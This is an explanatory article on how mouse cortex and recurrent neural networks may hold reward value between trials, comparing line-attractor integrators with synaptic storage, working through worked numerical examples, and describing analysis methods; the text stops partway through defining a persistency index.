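# How brains and recurrent networks store value in persistent population activity

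## Value, population activity and persistence

In neuroscience and in reinforcement learning (the study of how animals and machines learn from reward), the value of something is the reward that an animal or artificial agent expects from it. Agents learn values from experience, so an agent choosing among uncertain options has to remember how much reward each one has given and update that memory after every outcome. Researchers have proposed two main forms for this memory. In one, a population of neurons holds the value as persistent activity, which changes after an outcome and then stays steady until the next. In the other, outcomes change the strengths of the connections between neurons, and the activity follows from those strengths. Recurrent neural networks, which are artificial networks whose units feed back on one another, can store value in either way.

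### A choice between two water spouts

Much of the evidence comes from one laboratory task and its variants. *Context-dependent persistency as a coding mechanism* (Hattori and Komiyama, 2022) describes a version in which a thirsty, head-fixed mouse faces two water spouts. An amber light comes on for 2 or 2.5 seconds, during which the mouse must not lick. After a tone, it has up to two seconds to lick left or right, and may or may not get a drop of water. The next trial begins 5 to 7 seconds later. On each trial, the better spout has a 60% chance of receiving a drop and the other has a 10% chance. In other blocks of trials, the chances are 52.5% and 17.5%. The better side changes every 60 to 80 trials, without any signal to the mouse.

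A single outcome gives the mouse little evidence about which spout is better. A lick at the left spout goes unrewarded 40% of the time if that spout's reward probability is 60%, and 90% of the time if it is 10%, so one failure shifts the odds against left by a factor of only 2.25. With the closer pair of probabilities, the factor is about 1.7. The mouse has to pool many outcomes to do well, and it does. Danskin, Hattori and colleagues (2023), in *Exponential history integration with diverse temporal scales in retrosplenial cortex*, analysed 74 sessions from 14 mice and found that rewards as far as ten trials back still influenced the next choice. A trial with its pause takes at least seven seconds, so ten take more than a minute. As Pereira-Obilinovic, Hou and colleagues (2024) point out in *Brain mechanism of foraging*, that is far longer than the intrinsic time scales of neurons. Something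 else must therefore retain the information across trials.

The task also uses baiting, which means that a drop stays at a spout until the mouse collects it. (The odds above ignore this.) The longer a mouse neglects a spout, the more likely it is that a drop is waiting there. If the poor side has a 10% chance of receiving a drop on each trial, the chance that one is waiting is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%, after five trials and 61% after nine, slightly better than the rich side. In a standard two-armed bandit, uncollected rewards do not accumulate. *Robust and distributed neural representation of action values* covers both versions, with rats that chose between the two arms of a maze. The timing of trials also varies between laboratories. *Entropy-based metrics for predicting choice behavior based on local response to reward* describes mice that waited for random intervals drawn from an exponential distribution,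 so they could not use the time already spent waiting to predict when the next trial would start.

Some tasks with two reward sites can be solved without a running value. In *Inference-Based Decisions in a Hidden State Foraging Task*, one site gave a reward 90% of the time and the other never did, until a hidden switch reversed them. Early in training, the more rewards a mouse had collected at a site, the more failures it tolerated before leaving. That dependence weakened with practice, as expected if the mice had learned to infer whether the switch had happened instead of tracking how good the site had been. An animal could also remember recent outcomes individually, without summarising them. *Time-dependent deployment of medial prefrontal cortical representations in male mice* reports that prefrontal neurons represent specific past rewards and choices as well as combining them. Behaviour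 that depends on past reward is therefore a reason to look for a stored value, but it doesn't guarantee that one exists.

### Whose value, and value of what

The word "value" covers several quantities that a brain could store in different ways. One is cue value, the reward that a signal predicts. Ottenheimer, Hjort and colleagues (2023), in *A stable, distributed code for cue value in mouse cortex*, taught mice that some odours preceded a reward on every trial, others on half of the trials and others never. The mice had no choices to make and could recall each odour's value when they smelled it, so the task did not require them to keep that value active between presentations.

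The value of a state, or situation, is the reward expected from being in it, given how the agent usually behaves there. Foraging in a rich environment has a higher state value than foraging in a poor one. In *Dopaminergic reward signals shape foraging decisions through learned value expectations*, Kingsbury, May and Uchida (2026) found that mice spent more time in patches of water when the surroundings were rich, and that expectations of reward helped guide the decision to leave.

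The value of an action, written Q, is the reward expected from one particular action, such as licking left. In the two-spout task no cue marks the better side, so the mouse has to bring both action values to each trial from earlier ones. Three further quantities follow from the pair:

- The value difference, ΔQ, is the left value minus the right value. It determines which way the mouse leans.
- The chosen value is the value of whichever action the mouse takes.
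- The total value is the sum of the two. In both pairs of probabilities above the chances add up to 70%, so total value in this task moves with the mouse's recent choices and luck and says nothing about the block.

The reward prediction error is the reward received minus the reward expected, or here, the outcome minus the chosen value. Louie and Glimcher (2012), in *Efficient coding and the neural representation of value*, review evidence that different cells represent these quantities. Neurons in the parietal cortex of monkeys track the value of particular eye movements. Many neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex, on the underside of the frontal lobe, track the value of a juice whatever movement obtains it. Some cells in the striatum, a structure beneath the cortex, track chosen value. Louie and Glimcher argue that these cells cannot guide the choice, because their activity depends on the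 choice already made. They could still contribute to learning, since the prediction error depends on the chosen value. The activity of midbrain dopamine neurons resembles the error itself, with brief bursts after unexpected rewards and pauses when an expected reward does not come. A neuron "related to value" may therefore play any of several roles, only some of which involve storing value.

### The learning rule

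Nobody can observe a mouse's action values directly. Hattori and Komiyama estimated them by fitting a learning rule to the sequence of choices and rewards. After each trial *t*, the value of the chosen action moves part of the way towards the outcome:

Q_chosen(t+1) = Q_chosen(t) + α · [R(t) − Q_chosen(t)]

R(t) is 1 for a reward and 0 for none, and the bracket is the reward prediction error. The learning rate α lies between 0 and 1, and the model allows one rate for rewarded trials and another for unrewarded ones. The value of the other action decays at a forgetting rate δ:

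Q_unchosen(t+1) = (1 − δ) · Q_unchosen(t)

A logistic function, an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 1, then turns the value difference into the probability of licking left:

P_left(t) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β · [b + Q_left(t) − Q_right(t)]))

Here b is a fixed preference for one side, and β sets how sharply the choice depends on the difference in value between the two sides. The mouse licks at random when β is 0 and almost always chooses the side with the higher value when β is large.

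A mouse might start with a left value of 0.50 and a right value of 0.40, with a learning rate of 0.3 and a forgetting rate of 0.1. If it licks left and gets water, the prediction error is 1 − 0.50 = 0.50. The left value then rises by 0.3 × 0.50 to 0.65, while the right value shrinks to 0.9 × 0.40 = 0.36. The table also shows the result if the mouse licks left and gets no water, with the same learning rate. Its last row assumes no side preference and a β of 5, chosen for illustration.

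| | Before | After a reward | After no reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left value | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.35 |
| Right value | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Value difference (ΔQ) | 0.10 | 0.29 | −0.01 |
| Total value | 0.90 | 1.01 | 0.71 |
| Probability of licking left | 0.62 | 0.81 | 0.49 |

After a reward, the difference grows by 0.19, of which 0.15 comes from the prediction error and 0.04 from forgetting the other side. A circuit that stores the difference has to make both changes and then hold the result at 0.29 until the mouse next licks.

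The rule describes how mice choose but is not an optimal strategy, because it lowers the value of the neglected spout even though baiting raises the chance of reward there. For a mouse that keeps choosing the same side, the weight of an outcome *k* trials ago is α(1 − α)^(k−1), where α is the learning rate. At a learning rate of 0.3, the weight is 0.30 for the latest outcome, 0.21 for the one before and 0.012 for the tenth. This is exponential decay, in which the weight falls by the same proportion with each step back. Danskin and colleagues found that a hyperbolic curve, which drops faster at first and then has a longer tail, fitted the choices of real mice better. When they ran the same analysis on choices simulated with the learning rule, the exponential curve fitted better, so the method could detect exponential decay. The values that researchers compare with neural activity are therefore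 estimates from a good but imperfect model, and the error is likely to be largest for the distant past.

### Population states and coding axes

Suppose an experimenter records three neurons, A, B and C, and each fires 10 times a second when the two spouts have equal values. For every 0.1 increase in the value difference, A and C each fire 2 more spikes a second and B fires 1 fewer. At a difference of 0.10, the rates of A, B and C are (12, 9, 12). These three rates are the population state, a point in a space with one dimension for each neuron. After the rewarded trial, the difference is 0.29 and the state is (15.8, 7.1, 15.8).

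Both points lie on a straight line through (10, 10, 10). The line's direction, (2, −1, 2), is the coding axis for the value difference, and dividing it by 3 gives it a length of one. Subtracting (10, 10, 10) from a state, multiplying the result by the scaled axis neuron by neuron, and adding up the products gives the value readout. The readout is 3 for the first state and 8.7 for the second, in proportion to 0.10 and 0.29.

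When the amber light comes on, it raises A by 3 and B by 6, moving the state from (12, 9, 12) to (15, 15, 12). The reading along the value axis is still 3 because the light moves the state at a right angle to that axis. The states now fill a flat sheet within the three-dimensional space, with one direction for value and one for the light. Activity is low-dimensional when the states of many neurons stay close to such a line or sheet.

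Hattori and Komiyama applied the same logic to real recordings, imaging around 600 cells at a time in the retrosplenial cortex, an area towards the back of the brain near the midline. They used regression to estimate how strongly each cell's activity changed with the value difference, the chosen value and the total value. For each quantity, they scaled the list of weights to length one and used it as the coding axis. The three axes held almost all of the value information that a linear analysis could find, but most of the variation in activity lay outside them. Not all codes keep one fixed direction. Aoi, Mante and Pillow (2020), in *Prefrontal cortex exhibits multidimensional dynamic encoding during decision-making*, found that signals for context, sensory evidence and decisions spread over several dimensions and changed over time, with an early phase of steady accumulation followed by rotation.

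### Stability over seconds, trials and days

A code is persistent if the same neurons carry a variable in the same way at different times. The meaning of a finding of persistence depends greatly on how far apart those times are.

Within a trial, persistence spans the few seconds between the light and the lick. Suppose that a value difference of 0.10 puts the three neurons at (12, 9, 12) early in this period and at (11, 12, 10) late in it. In this dynamic code, the value can still be read from the new pattern, but a reading along the old axis gives zero. *Stable and dynamic representations of value in the prefrontal cortex* (Enel, Wallis and Rich, 2020) describes both stable and dynamic codes in macaque monkeys.

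The value should change after each outcome, so a constant level of activity across trials would be a failure of memory. The axis should stay the same, while the population's position along it moves after each outcome and then holds through the pause. Recordings from only the seconds before the lick cannot establish this, because the code would also look stable within each trial if the circuit kept the value in its connections during the pause and rebuilt the same pattern of activity each time the light came on.

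Neurons that carry value on one day may still do so months later. Zhang, Livi and colleagues (2024), in *The representation of decision variables in orbitofrontal cortex is longitudinally stable*, followed individual cells for up to 40 weeks in mice choosing between juices and concluded that the cells kept their roles. Ottenheimer and colleagues likewise found that prefrontal codes for the odours they used survived across days. Neither result shows that activity persists between trials, because a neuron can respond to the same odour in the same way every day and be silent in between. Persistent activity also doesn't guarantee stability across days, since a population could hold a value faithfully for an hour on an axis that has moved by the following week. *A persistent prefrontal reference frame across time and task rules* reviews evidence from sensory cortex, the hippocampus and other areas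 of representational drift, a gradual change in the set of neurons that respond to the same stimulus.

### Learning in weights and learning in activity

A recurrent neural network makes the difference between the two forms of storage explicit. At each time step the network computes a new state from its previous state and its current input:

h(t+1) = f(W · h(t) + U · x(t))

The list h is the network's population state, the activity of every unit. The input x might encode the last choice and whether a reward followed. The tables W and U hold the connection strengths, or weights, and f is a fixed function that usually keeps activity within bounds. Because h appears on both sides of the equation, an input can affect the state long after it ends.

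Such a network can learn at two speeds. During training, an algorithm adjusts the weights in small steps over thousands of trials. If the experimenter then freezes the weights, any further learning happens in h. A reward enters as input and changes the state, and the recurrent connections carry the new state forward to the next choice. Hattori and Komiyama trained some networks of this kind on the best available choice for each trial and others on 50,472 decisions by expert mice, a method called behavioural cloning. The networks received the outcome as input only in the single time step after a choice and had to preserve it until the next one. With frozen weights they still adjusted their choices to recent rewards, so learning from reward does not require connections to change from trial to trial. Reward was only an input to these networks, since training scored how well they matched the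 target choices, not how much water they earned.

The two speeds are harder to separate in a living brain, because synapses can also change quickly. Pereira-Obilinovic and colleagues compared two model circuits for the two-spout task. In one, connections stay fixed and prediction errors push the activity along a line attractor, a continuous row of resting states. In the other, each prediction error changes the connections, which moves a point attractor, a single resting state, to a new place. Both circuits adjusted their choices to the changing rewards, and their activity was graded by value and lasted through the pause between trials. Value could therefore be stored in synapses even when recordings show value-related activity that persists from one trial to the next.

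## Theory: how a circuit can hold a value between trials

Activity in a single neuron dies away within tens of milliseconds once its input stops, but the pause between trials in the two-spout task lasts about six seconds. *Attractor and integrator networks in the brain* (Khona and Fiete, 2021) reviews the standard explanation of how circuits bridge such gaps, which is positive feedback. Neurons that excite one another, or that inhibit each other's inhibitors, can replace activity as fast as it decays. Both circuits that Pereira-Obilinovic and colleagues compared rely on positive feedback, but the neural integrator's feedback is fixed and exactly cancels decay, while the synaptic storage circuit's is weaker than decay and changes after every outcome.

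### Two circuits with the same layout

Each circuit has a valuation network, which holds the two action values during the pause, and an action selection network, which makes the choice. The action selection network contains one group of neurons for each action, and the two groups inhibit each other. Input from the valuation network tends to give the group for the more valuable action an initial lead. A go signal briefly strengthens the feedback within both groups, so any small lead grows until one group reaches 30 spikes a second and determines the choice. The outcome follows immediately and determines the reward prediction error.

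The neural integrator stores each action value as a position along its own line attractor. The two lines are orthogonal in the space of population states, although many neurons contribute to both. After a left choice, a 100-millisecond input pushes the state along the left line, upwards if the prediction error is positive and downwards if it is negative. This input must be specific to the action, because a push along the right line would change the value of the right choice instead. The action selection network has no connections back to the integrator, because choice signals could overwrite the stored values.

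In the synaptic storage circuit, the valuation network has a separate group of neurons for each action, and an action's value depends on the strength of the connections within its group. The prediction error reaches the whole network as a single number. What makes learning specific is the choice itself: signals from the action selection network briefly raise activity in the chosen group, and synapses change only where activity has risen. If *w* is the average connection strength within the chosen group and *k* is the number of the trial, the rule is

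w(k+1) = λ · w(k) + A · RPE(k)

Here RPE is the prediction error, A sets the size of each step, and λ controls forgetting (λ = 1 means no forgetting). Connections in the other group change only through forgetting. The rule closely resembles the one that Hattori and Komiyama fitted to mice, but it updates connection strengths instead of action values.

Earlier synaptic models of foraging stored value in the connections leading into the action selection network, whose activity reset after each trial. They could not account for the graded activity recorded between trials in the frontal and retrosplenial cortex of mice. Pereira-Obilinovic and colleagues obtained such activity by moving the synaptic changes to the recurrent connections of the valuation network.

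### A line of resting states

Ságodi, Martín-Sánchez and colleagues (2024), in *Back to the Continuous Attractor*, give an example of a line attractor that is small enough to work through by hand. Two units receive a constant input of 1, and each inhibits the other with a strength of 1. As long as neither unit falls silent, their activities x₁ and x₂ change at these rates:

rate of change of x₁ = −x₁ + (1 − x₂)

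rate of change of x₂ = −x₂ + (1 − x₁)

Both rates of change are zero whenever x₁ and x₂ add up to 1, so the resting states form a line. The difference x₁ − x₂ can represent the value difference. If it is 0.10, the units rest at x₁ = 0.55 and x₂ = 0.45.

Suppose a disturbance adds 0.1 to both units. At (0.65, 0.55), both rates of change are −0.2, so the two activities fall equally until they return to (0.55, 0.45). The difference stays at 0.10 throughout. Suppose a reward then raises the value difference to 0.29, as in the earlier example. An input that adds 0.095 to the first unit and subtracts 0.095 from the second moves the state to (0.645, 0.355). These activities also sum to 1, so the state stays there.

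A line attractor resists pushes across the line but not along it (Strock, Hinaut and Rougier, 2019, *A Robust Model of Gated Working Memory*). An integrator needs this freedom along the line so that prediction errors can update the value. But noise can also move the state along the line, and nothing pulls it back. If the noise is random from moment to moment, the typical error grows with the square root of time, so it is about 2.4 times as large after six seconds as after one. Pereira-Obilinovic and colleagues found in simulations that strong input noise made the integrator's stored values wander, and they predict that memory for value will get worse as the pause gets longer.

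### How exact the feedback must be

The line in this example exists only because the inhibition has a strength of exactly 1. For any other strength *w*, subtracting one equation from the other gives an equation for the difference, *r*. Adding an outside input *I* and the time constant *T* of a single unit, it becomes

T · (rate of change of r) = −r + w·r + I = −(1 − w)·r + I

The term −*r* is decay and *w*·*r* is feedback. When *w* is 1, they cancel, and *r* changes only when there is input. The circuit then adds up its inputs over time, so it is an integrator. When *w* is below 1 and the input is zero, activity decays exponentially with a time constant of *T*/(1 − *w*).

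For a unit with a time constant of 20 milliseconds to lose less than 10% of its activity over six seconds, the circuit's time constant must be at least 6 / −ln(0.9), or about 57 seconds, which is nearly 3,000 times the unit's own. This requires 1 − *w* to be at most 0.020/57, or about 0.00035.

| Feedback gain (w) | Time constant | Activity left after 6 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.2 s | almost none |
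| 0.99 | 2 s | 5% |
| 0.999 | 20 s | 74% |
| 0.99965 | 57 s | 90% |
| 1 | no decay | 100% |
| 1.001 | activity grows | 135% |
| 1.01 | activity grows | about 20 times the start |

With a gain of 0.99, a value difference of 0.29 would shrink to 0.014 before the next trial. If the gain is above 1, activity grows until something limits it. The two-unit circuit then has only two resting states instead of a line of them, each with one unit silent, so it can retain which side was better but not by how much. Theorists call this need for exact feedback the fine-tuning problem. Real synapses are unreliable from one spike to the next, and their strengths change over seconds and days, so an error of a few parts in ten thousand seems hard to avoid.

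Some continuous attractors need symmetric connections rather than an exact gain. Khona and Fiete describe circuits in which neighbouring neurons excite one another and inhibit those further away, so that a bump of activity forms. The bump can rest at any position if the connections follow the same pattern around every neuron. If the symmetry is poor, it settles at one of a few positions.

### A resting state that moves

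The same equation describes synaptic storage if *w* is well below 1 and the input *I* is constant. For a given *w*, activity then has one resting state, a point attractor at I/(1 − w), and returns to it from either side. Raising *w* moves the resting state up, so the circuit can represent any value in a range by adjusting *w*.

In the simulations by Pereira-Obilinovic and colleagues, the background input was 0.1 and, in the main foraging runs, the step size A was 0.12. If we ignore the weak inhibition between the groups, a gain of 0.80 gives a resting state of 0.1/(1 − 0.80) = 0.50. A reward then produces a prediction error of 0.50 and raises the gain by 0.12 × 0.50 = 0.06, while a missing reward lowers it by the same amount. The time constants in the table assume units of 20 milliseconds, as before.

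| | Gain (w) | Resting activity | Time constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| After no reward | 0.74 | 0.38 | 77 ms |
| Before the outcome | 0.80 | 0.50 | 100 ms |
| After a reward | 0.86 | 0.71 | 143 ms |

Activity rises by 0.21 after the reward but falls by only 0.12 without it, because the resting state climbs more steeply as the gain approaches 1. The circuit therefore follows the learning rule closely but not exactly.

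Only the synapses in this circuit are slow. The circuit settles within a few tenths of a second, yet its activity stays at 0.71 for the whole pause because the connections and the background input do not change. Errors in the weights also do much less harm here than in the integrator. If every connection became 1% stronger at a gain of 0.80, the resting state would move from 0.50 to 0.52 and stop there. In the integrator, a 1% error either erases 95% of the memory in six seconds or multiplies it by 20.

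### Why choices and recordings fit both

In simulated sessions with three-second pauses and new reward probabilities every 100 trials, both circuits divided their choices between the options roughly in proportion to the rewards available. Pereira-Obilinovic and colleagues also fitted a reduced version of each model to mouse choices, and both did about as well as standard models of foraging behaviour. The similar performance is unsurprising because both circuits add a prediction error to a stored number, and we cannot tell from behaviour whether that number is a firing rate or a connection strength.

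Recordings of undisturbed activity have the same limitation. Plotting the population state for every pause gives a row of points along a coding axis in both circuits. All of these points are resting states at the same time in the integrator, whereas each was the only resting state on its own trial in the synaptic circuit. Khona and Fiete list further signs of an attractor, including return after a disturbance and stability without changing outside input. The second is hard to establish in a brain, where a steady signal from another area could be holding the activity in place.

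### Predictions that separate the models

The most direct test is to disturb the valuation network during the pause. In the synaptic circuit, activity returns to its earlier level, and the next choice depends on the same value as before. In the integrator, any part of the disturbance along a value axis remains, so the animal should choose as if it had received different rewards.

The size of the shift depends on the direction of the push. In the simulated integrator, pushes in random directions had to be three to five times as strong as pushes along the value axis to have a comparable effect. So did uniform pushes, which change every neuron by the same amount. Uniform pushes resemble optogenetic stimulation, in which light drives genetically modified neurons, often many at once. A weak or badly aimed disturbance could therefore leave an integrator's memory almost intact, and an experimenter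 could mistake that memory for synaptic storage.

A stimulation test is more sensitive when it targets the neurons that code value most strongly. In Pereira-Obilinovic and colleagues' simulated network, stimulating the 10% of neurons that most strongly coded the value of one action produced 83% of the change in value coding. The exact figures are specific to this network because they depend on how evenly the neurons share the code.

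The timing of the push also matters. In the synaptic model, a push during the pause cannot change the synapses because there is no prediction error then. A push at the moment of the outcome could change them, and its effect would then last under either model. Recovery is weaker evidence than a lasting shift, because an integrator elsewhere in the brain could restore activity in the disturbed area.

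The two circuits should also differ in how quickly fluctuations in activity die away, which can be measured without intervening. In the synaptic circuit, the connections that set the value also set the time constant. Dividing one formula by the other shows that the time constant equals T/I times the resting activity, or 200 milliseconds times the value in the example above. Random fluctuations in an action's group should therefore die away more slowly when the action's value is high. In the integrator, the connections are the same at every value, so the time scale of fluctuations should not depend on value.

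The models also differ in the signals that reach the valuation network:

- The integrator needs a prediction error that targets different neurons after left and right choices and pushes activity along the matching value axis. Synaptic storage works with one global error signal.
- Synaptic storage needs choice signals from the action selection network, and blocking them should impair learning. In the integrator, such signals should be weak or should arrive at right angles to the value axes.

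### The case for synaptic storage

Pereira-Obilinovic and colleagues favour synaptic storage, mainly because it withstands changes in both activity and connections. The integrator is also more likely to fail as it holds more values, since each one needs its own finely tuned line. It also needs a prediction error that reaches different targets depending on the action, whereas researchers have long described dopamine as a broadcast signal, which suits synaptic storage. Pereira-Obilinovic and colleagues know of no evidence that dopamine neurons select their targets by action, but they allow that noradrenaline or other inputs from beneath the cortex might.

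In other tasks, one site gives a reward only when the other does not. A failure on the left then suggests that the right will give a reward, so one value should rise as the other falls. The synaptic circuit can achieve this with stronger shared inhibition between the two groups, because strengthening one group then suppresses the other. An integrator would need either value axes that point in opposite directions or a prediction error that pushes the two values in opposite directions. To learn a new task, it would have to change those alignments, and it is unclear whether local learning rules could do that.

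The tests of robustness were not quite equal, however. For the integrator, Pereira-Obilinovic and colleagues moved the feedback away from its exact value and observed the drift. For synaptic storage, they varied the connections at random in groups of 200 neurons. Those changes largely averaged out, but a change shared by all the connections would not. By the formula above, strengthening them all by 1% raises the resting activity by 4% at a gain of 0.80 and by nearly 7% at 0.86. Synaptic storage is still far more robust than the integrator, but its highest values are the easiest to disturb.

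They also cite recordings from monkeys by Cavanagh and colleagues (2016) as support for the prediction about fluctuations. That study related the time scale of a neuron's resting activity to how well the neuron coded value, whereas the model predicts that the time scale within the same group of neurons changes as the value changes.

The synaptic model is also demanding, because recurrent synapses must change by the right amount within seconds of every outcome. *Choice-selective sequences dominate in cortical relative to thalamic inputs to NAc* describes a similar pair of models for the nucleus accumbens, a part of the striatum. One relies on dopamine to change synapses rapidly. The researchers built the other because it was unclear whether synapses there change that fast. It uses the prediction error as an input to a trained recurrent network with fixed connections.

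Training may also weaken the objection about action-specific errors. In the networks that Hattori and Komiyama trained, the learned connections updated the network's state appropriately after each choice and its outcome. A brain's valuation circuit could likewise combine a global error signal with a trace of the recent choice, so it would not need separate dopamine neurons for each action. Experiments would have to test whether cortex does this.

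### Replacing the line with small steps

The integrator that Pereira-Obilinovic and colleagues tested was linear or nearly so, and they acknowledge that stronger nonlinearity could make it more robust. Nikitchenko and Koulakov, in *Neural integrator*, analyse a strongly nonlinear circuit for the oculomotor system, which must hold the eyes still after each movement. Each unit switches on when its input rises above an upper threshold and off only when the input falls below a lower one. Between the two thresholds, it keeps its current state. The circuit stores a quantity as the number of units that are on, so its resting states form a series of separate states instead of a continuous line. A small error in the feedback does not switch any unit, so the stored value does not change.

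Noise still occasionally flips a unit, so the stored value leaks. Nikitchenko and Koulakov show that the time constant of this leak is the typical time between spontaneous flips divided by the tuning error. Without two-state units, the synaptic time constant replaces the flip time in this formula. It is about 0.1 seconds for slow NMDA synapses, so a memory with a time constant of 57 seconds requires a tuning error of no more than about 0.18%. With two-state units that flip only about once every five seconds, the error can be almost 9%.

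The drawback is that the circuit may not respond to small inputs, because they do not reach any unit's threshold. In a value memory, a slight prediction error might then leave the stored value unchanged. Nikitchenko and Koulakov argue that including some units with closely spaced thresholds may remove this problem. Their model also accounts for the finding that neurons in the goldfish oculomotor system fire at different rates for the same eye position, depending on the direction of the last movement. In a value circuit built this way, the population state for a value of 0.50 should similarly depend on whether the value rose to that level through rewards or fell to it through failures.

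Strock and colleagues describe a different remedy, proposed by Lim and Goldman in 2013, that uses negative feedback proportional to the rate at which activity changes. This feedback adds a constant *k* to the unit's time constant *T*, so activity decays with a time constant of (*T* + *k*)/(1 − *w*). If *k* is one second, the tolerable error in *w* rises from 0.035% to about 1.8%. The feedback also opposes wanted changes, so a prediction error signal must be about 51 times as strong to produce the same shift.

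### Slow manifolds

Ságodi and colleagues question how much losing an exact line matters. They apply a theorem about systems in which activity returns to the line much faster than it moves along the line. After a small enough change in the weights, most of the resting states may vanish, but a curve of the same shape remains close to the old line. Activity still returns to this curve and then drifts slowly along it. Such a curve, or its equivalent in more dimensions, is called a slow manifold. The average memory error after time *t* is at most *t* multiplied by the fastest drift speed on the manifold.

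The theorem explains why damage to an integrator is gradual. Halving the error in the weights halves the drift. But the theorem doesn't guarantee that the drift is slow enough to hold a value. To guarantee an error below 0.03 over six seconds, the drift must stay below 0.005 per second. In the one-dimensional circuit with 20-millisecond units, a gain of 0.99 produces a drift of 0.5 per second when activity is 1. This is 100 times that limit, so the value disappears even though activity remains on the manifold.

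Training can produce much slower solutions. Ságodi and colleagues trained several types of recurrent network, with 64 to 256 units, to track a direction or to remember the position of a target on a circle. All the solutions contained a slow ring of states. On the direction task, errors stayed within the predicted limit for the 256 time steps used in training. Over longer periods, most networks settled into a limited number of resting states, and those with fewer resting states made larger errors. A circuit that has learned to hold a value through a six-second pause might therefore fail if an experimenter extends the pause to a minute.

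Results on related tasks also suggest that exact lines are unnecessary. Haputhanthri, Storan and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and controlling the geometry of memory organization in RNNs*, trained networks to add two numbers presented at different moments, which resembles adding prediction errors to a stored value. In networks whose recurrent connections fed activity back along only one direction, the solution was a row of states with very little drift rather than an exact line attractor. Those trials lasted 20 times a unit's time constant, whereas a six-second pause is 300 times a time constant of 20 milliseconds. *Divisive Normalization Shapes Low-Rank Slow Manifolds for Continuous Working Memory* (2026) reports that networks learned especially flat memories when each unit's response was scaled down by the activity of the others. This result held across network sizes and random starting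 points.

Strock and colleagues found that a random network could learn to hold a number despite irrelevant inputs. They trained only its output connections, and the output fed back into the network. The method worked over a wide range of network sizes and connection strengths. They also built a three-unit version by hand, in which the stored number M becomes tanh(b·M)/b at each step (tanh is an S-shaped function that is nearly straight around zero). With b at 0.001, a stored 1 loses about one part in three million per step. But b and 1/b have to cancel, and a 1% mismatch would change the number by 1% at every step, so even if learning supplies the precision an integrator needs, something must then maintain it.

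*Reconstruction differences rival individual differences in the fly compass connectome* (2026) reports that changing the weights by 1% disrupted trained networks based on the wiring of the fruit fly's compass, a circuit that tracks the fly's heading. Pilot networks with shuffled wiring stored heading on a distorted ring and were just as sensitive, so keeping an approximate ring did not protect the memory. Training with noise made the networks more robust but less accurate.

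Living flies seem to manage with an imperfect memory of their heading. At a lag of 40 seconds, the mismatch between compass activity and true heading spread about eight times faster in darkness than with a bright cue, as expected if vision corrects a slowly drifting circuit. In the two-spout task, the mouse can't see the correct value, but outcomes partly correct the stored one. If the stored left value is too high, the next left outcome produces a prediction error that is too low by the same amount, and an update with a learning rate of 0.3 removes 30% of the mistake. The value of the side the mouse neglects is not corrected this way.

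### Memory in oscillations

Park, Ságodi and Sokół (2023), in *Persistent learning signals and working memory without continuous attractors*, propose storing graded values in oscillations instead of along a line. In a periodic attractor, the population state keeps moving around a closed loop. A push off the loop dies away, but a push forwards along it leaves the state permanently ahead of where it would have been, and the size of that lead can represent a quantity. Small changes in the weights alter the loop's shape or how fast the state moves around it, but don't destroy the loop, so the circuit avoids the fine-tuning problem in its usual form. Park and colleagues extend the idea to combinations of oscillations and use it to build a memory for heading.

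A value stored in the phase of an oscillation is harder to read out than one stored as a position on a line, because phase is defined only relative to another rhythm. If one rhythm changed speed and the other did not, the stored value would appear to change. Ságodi and colleagues note that a linear readout may not be enough. The firing rates would also rise and fall throughout the pause, whereas the neurons that prompted the two foraging models kept a steady, graded rate. A slow manifold or a moving point attractor explains those recordings more naturally.

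## How a persistent value code is measured

A recording from the two-spout task tracks each neuron's activity throughout every trial. Hattori and Komiyama filmed neurons containing a fluorescent protein that glows more brightly when the neuron fires. They converted the brightness into estimated spiking, put all neurons on a common scale and averaged their activity in 200-millisecond bins. They excluded trials in which the mouse licked too early or not at all. The analysis also used estimates of each action's value on every trial, which came from the learning rule.

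The table lists the main methods for finding a value code and testing how it persists. Fixed-point search and eigenvalue analysis require a network's equations, so they work only on artificial networks and models. The other methods also work on recordings from brains.

| Method | Input | Output | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-neuron regression | One neuron's activity and the values on each trial | A weight and its t-value | Does this neuron's activity change with value? |
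| Persistency index | Every neuron's t-values at many times | One number, usually between 0 and 1 | Do the same neurons carry value throughout? |
| Linear decoder | All neurons' activity on each trial | A predicted value | Can value be read from the population? |
| Cross-temporal decoding | The same, at many times | A grid of accuracies | Does a readout from one time work at another? |
| Targeted dimensionality reduction | Regression weights of all neurons | A coding axis and the position along it | How does the population move as value changes? |
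| Demixed subspace principal component analysis | All neurons' activity and the values | Value axes and the main remaining dimensions | What else changes in the population? |
| Fixed-point search | The network's equations | Resting states | Where can the network stay without input? |
| Eigenvalues of the linearised update | The equations and a resting state | A time constant for each direction | How fast does a disturbance die away? |
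| Contraction factor | Position along a coding axis over a short period | One number | Do fluctuations shrink or grow? |

### Regression on single neurons

For each neuron and time bin, Hattori and Komiyama fitted this equation across trials:

activity = β_C · C + β_ΔQ · ΔQ + β_ch · Q_chosen + β_Σ · ΣQ + β₀

C is 1 or −1 depending on the side the mouse chose, and ΣQ is the total value. The weight β_ΔQ measures how much the neuron's activity changes with the value difference when the other terms stay the same. The t-value is this weight divided by its standard error, and it shows how clearly the effect stands out from noise. If no neurons carried value, 5% would still have a t-value beyond about ±2 by chance, or about 30 in a population of 600.

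The equation includes choice because mice usually lick the side they value more. Without that term, a neuron involved only in preparing left licks would appear to code a high left value. The mouse also has to sample both sides, because if it always licked left, the chosen value would equal the left value, which is half the sum of ΔQ and the total value. No regression could then separate the chosen value, ΔQ and the total value.

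Linear regression misses neurons that respond mainly to a middle value, so Enel and colleagues treated the four reward values in their monkey task as separate categories. In each of the two frontal areas they recorded, about 13% of units encoded value in a way that this analysis detected and linear regression did not.

Researchers often report the percentage of neurons that pass a test for encoding value at each moment. Kimmel, Elsayed and colleagues point out in *Value and choice as separable and stable representations in orbitofrontal cortex* (2020) that this percentage can stay constant while the neurons that make it up change, so researchers need to follow each neuron over time to show that the code persists.

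### The persistency index

Hattori and Komiyama's index is based on how much each neuron's value tuning varies over time. They calculated its t-value for ΔQ in every 200-millisecond bin from five seconds before the amber light to two seconds after it came on. These 35 bins cover most of the pause between trials as well as the wait before the lick. They then took the standard deviation of each neuron's 35 t-values and added up the results for all neurons, including those with no significant tuning. If S is this sum, the index is

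persistency index = (S_shuffled − S_recorded) / (S_shuffled − S_sorted)

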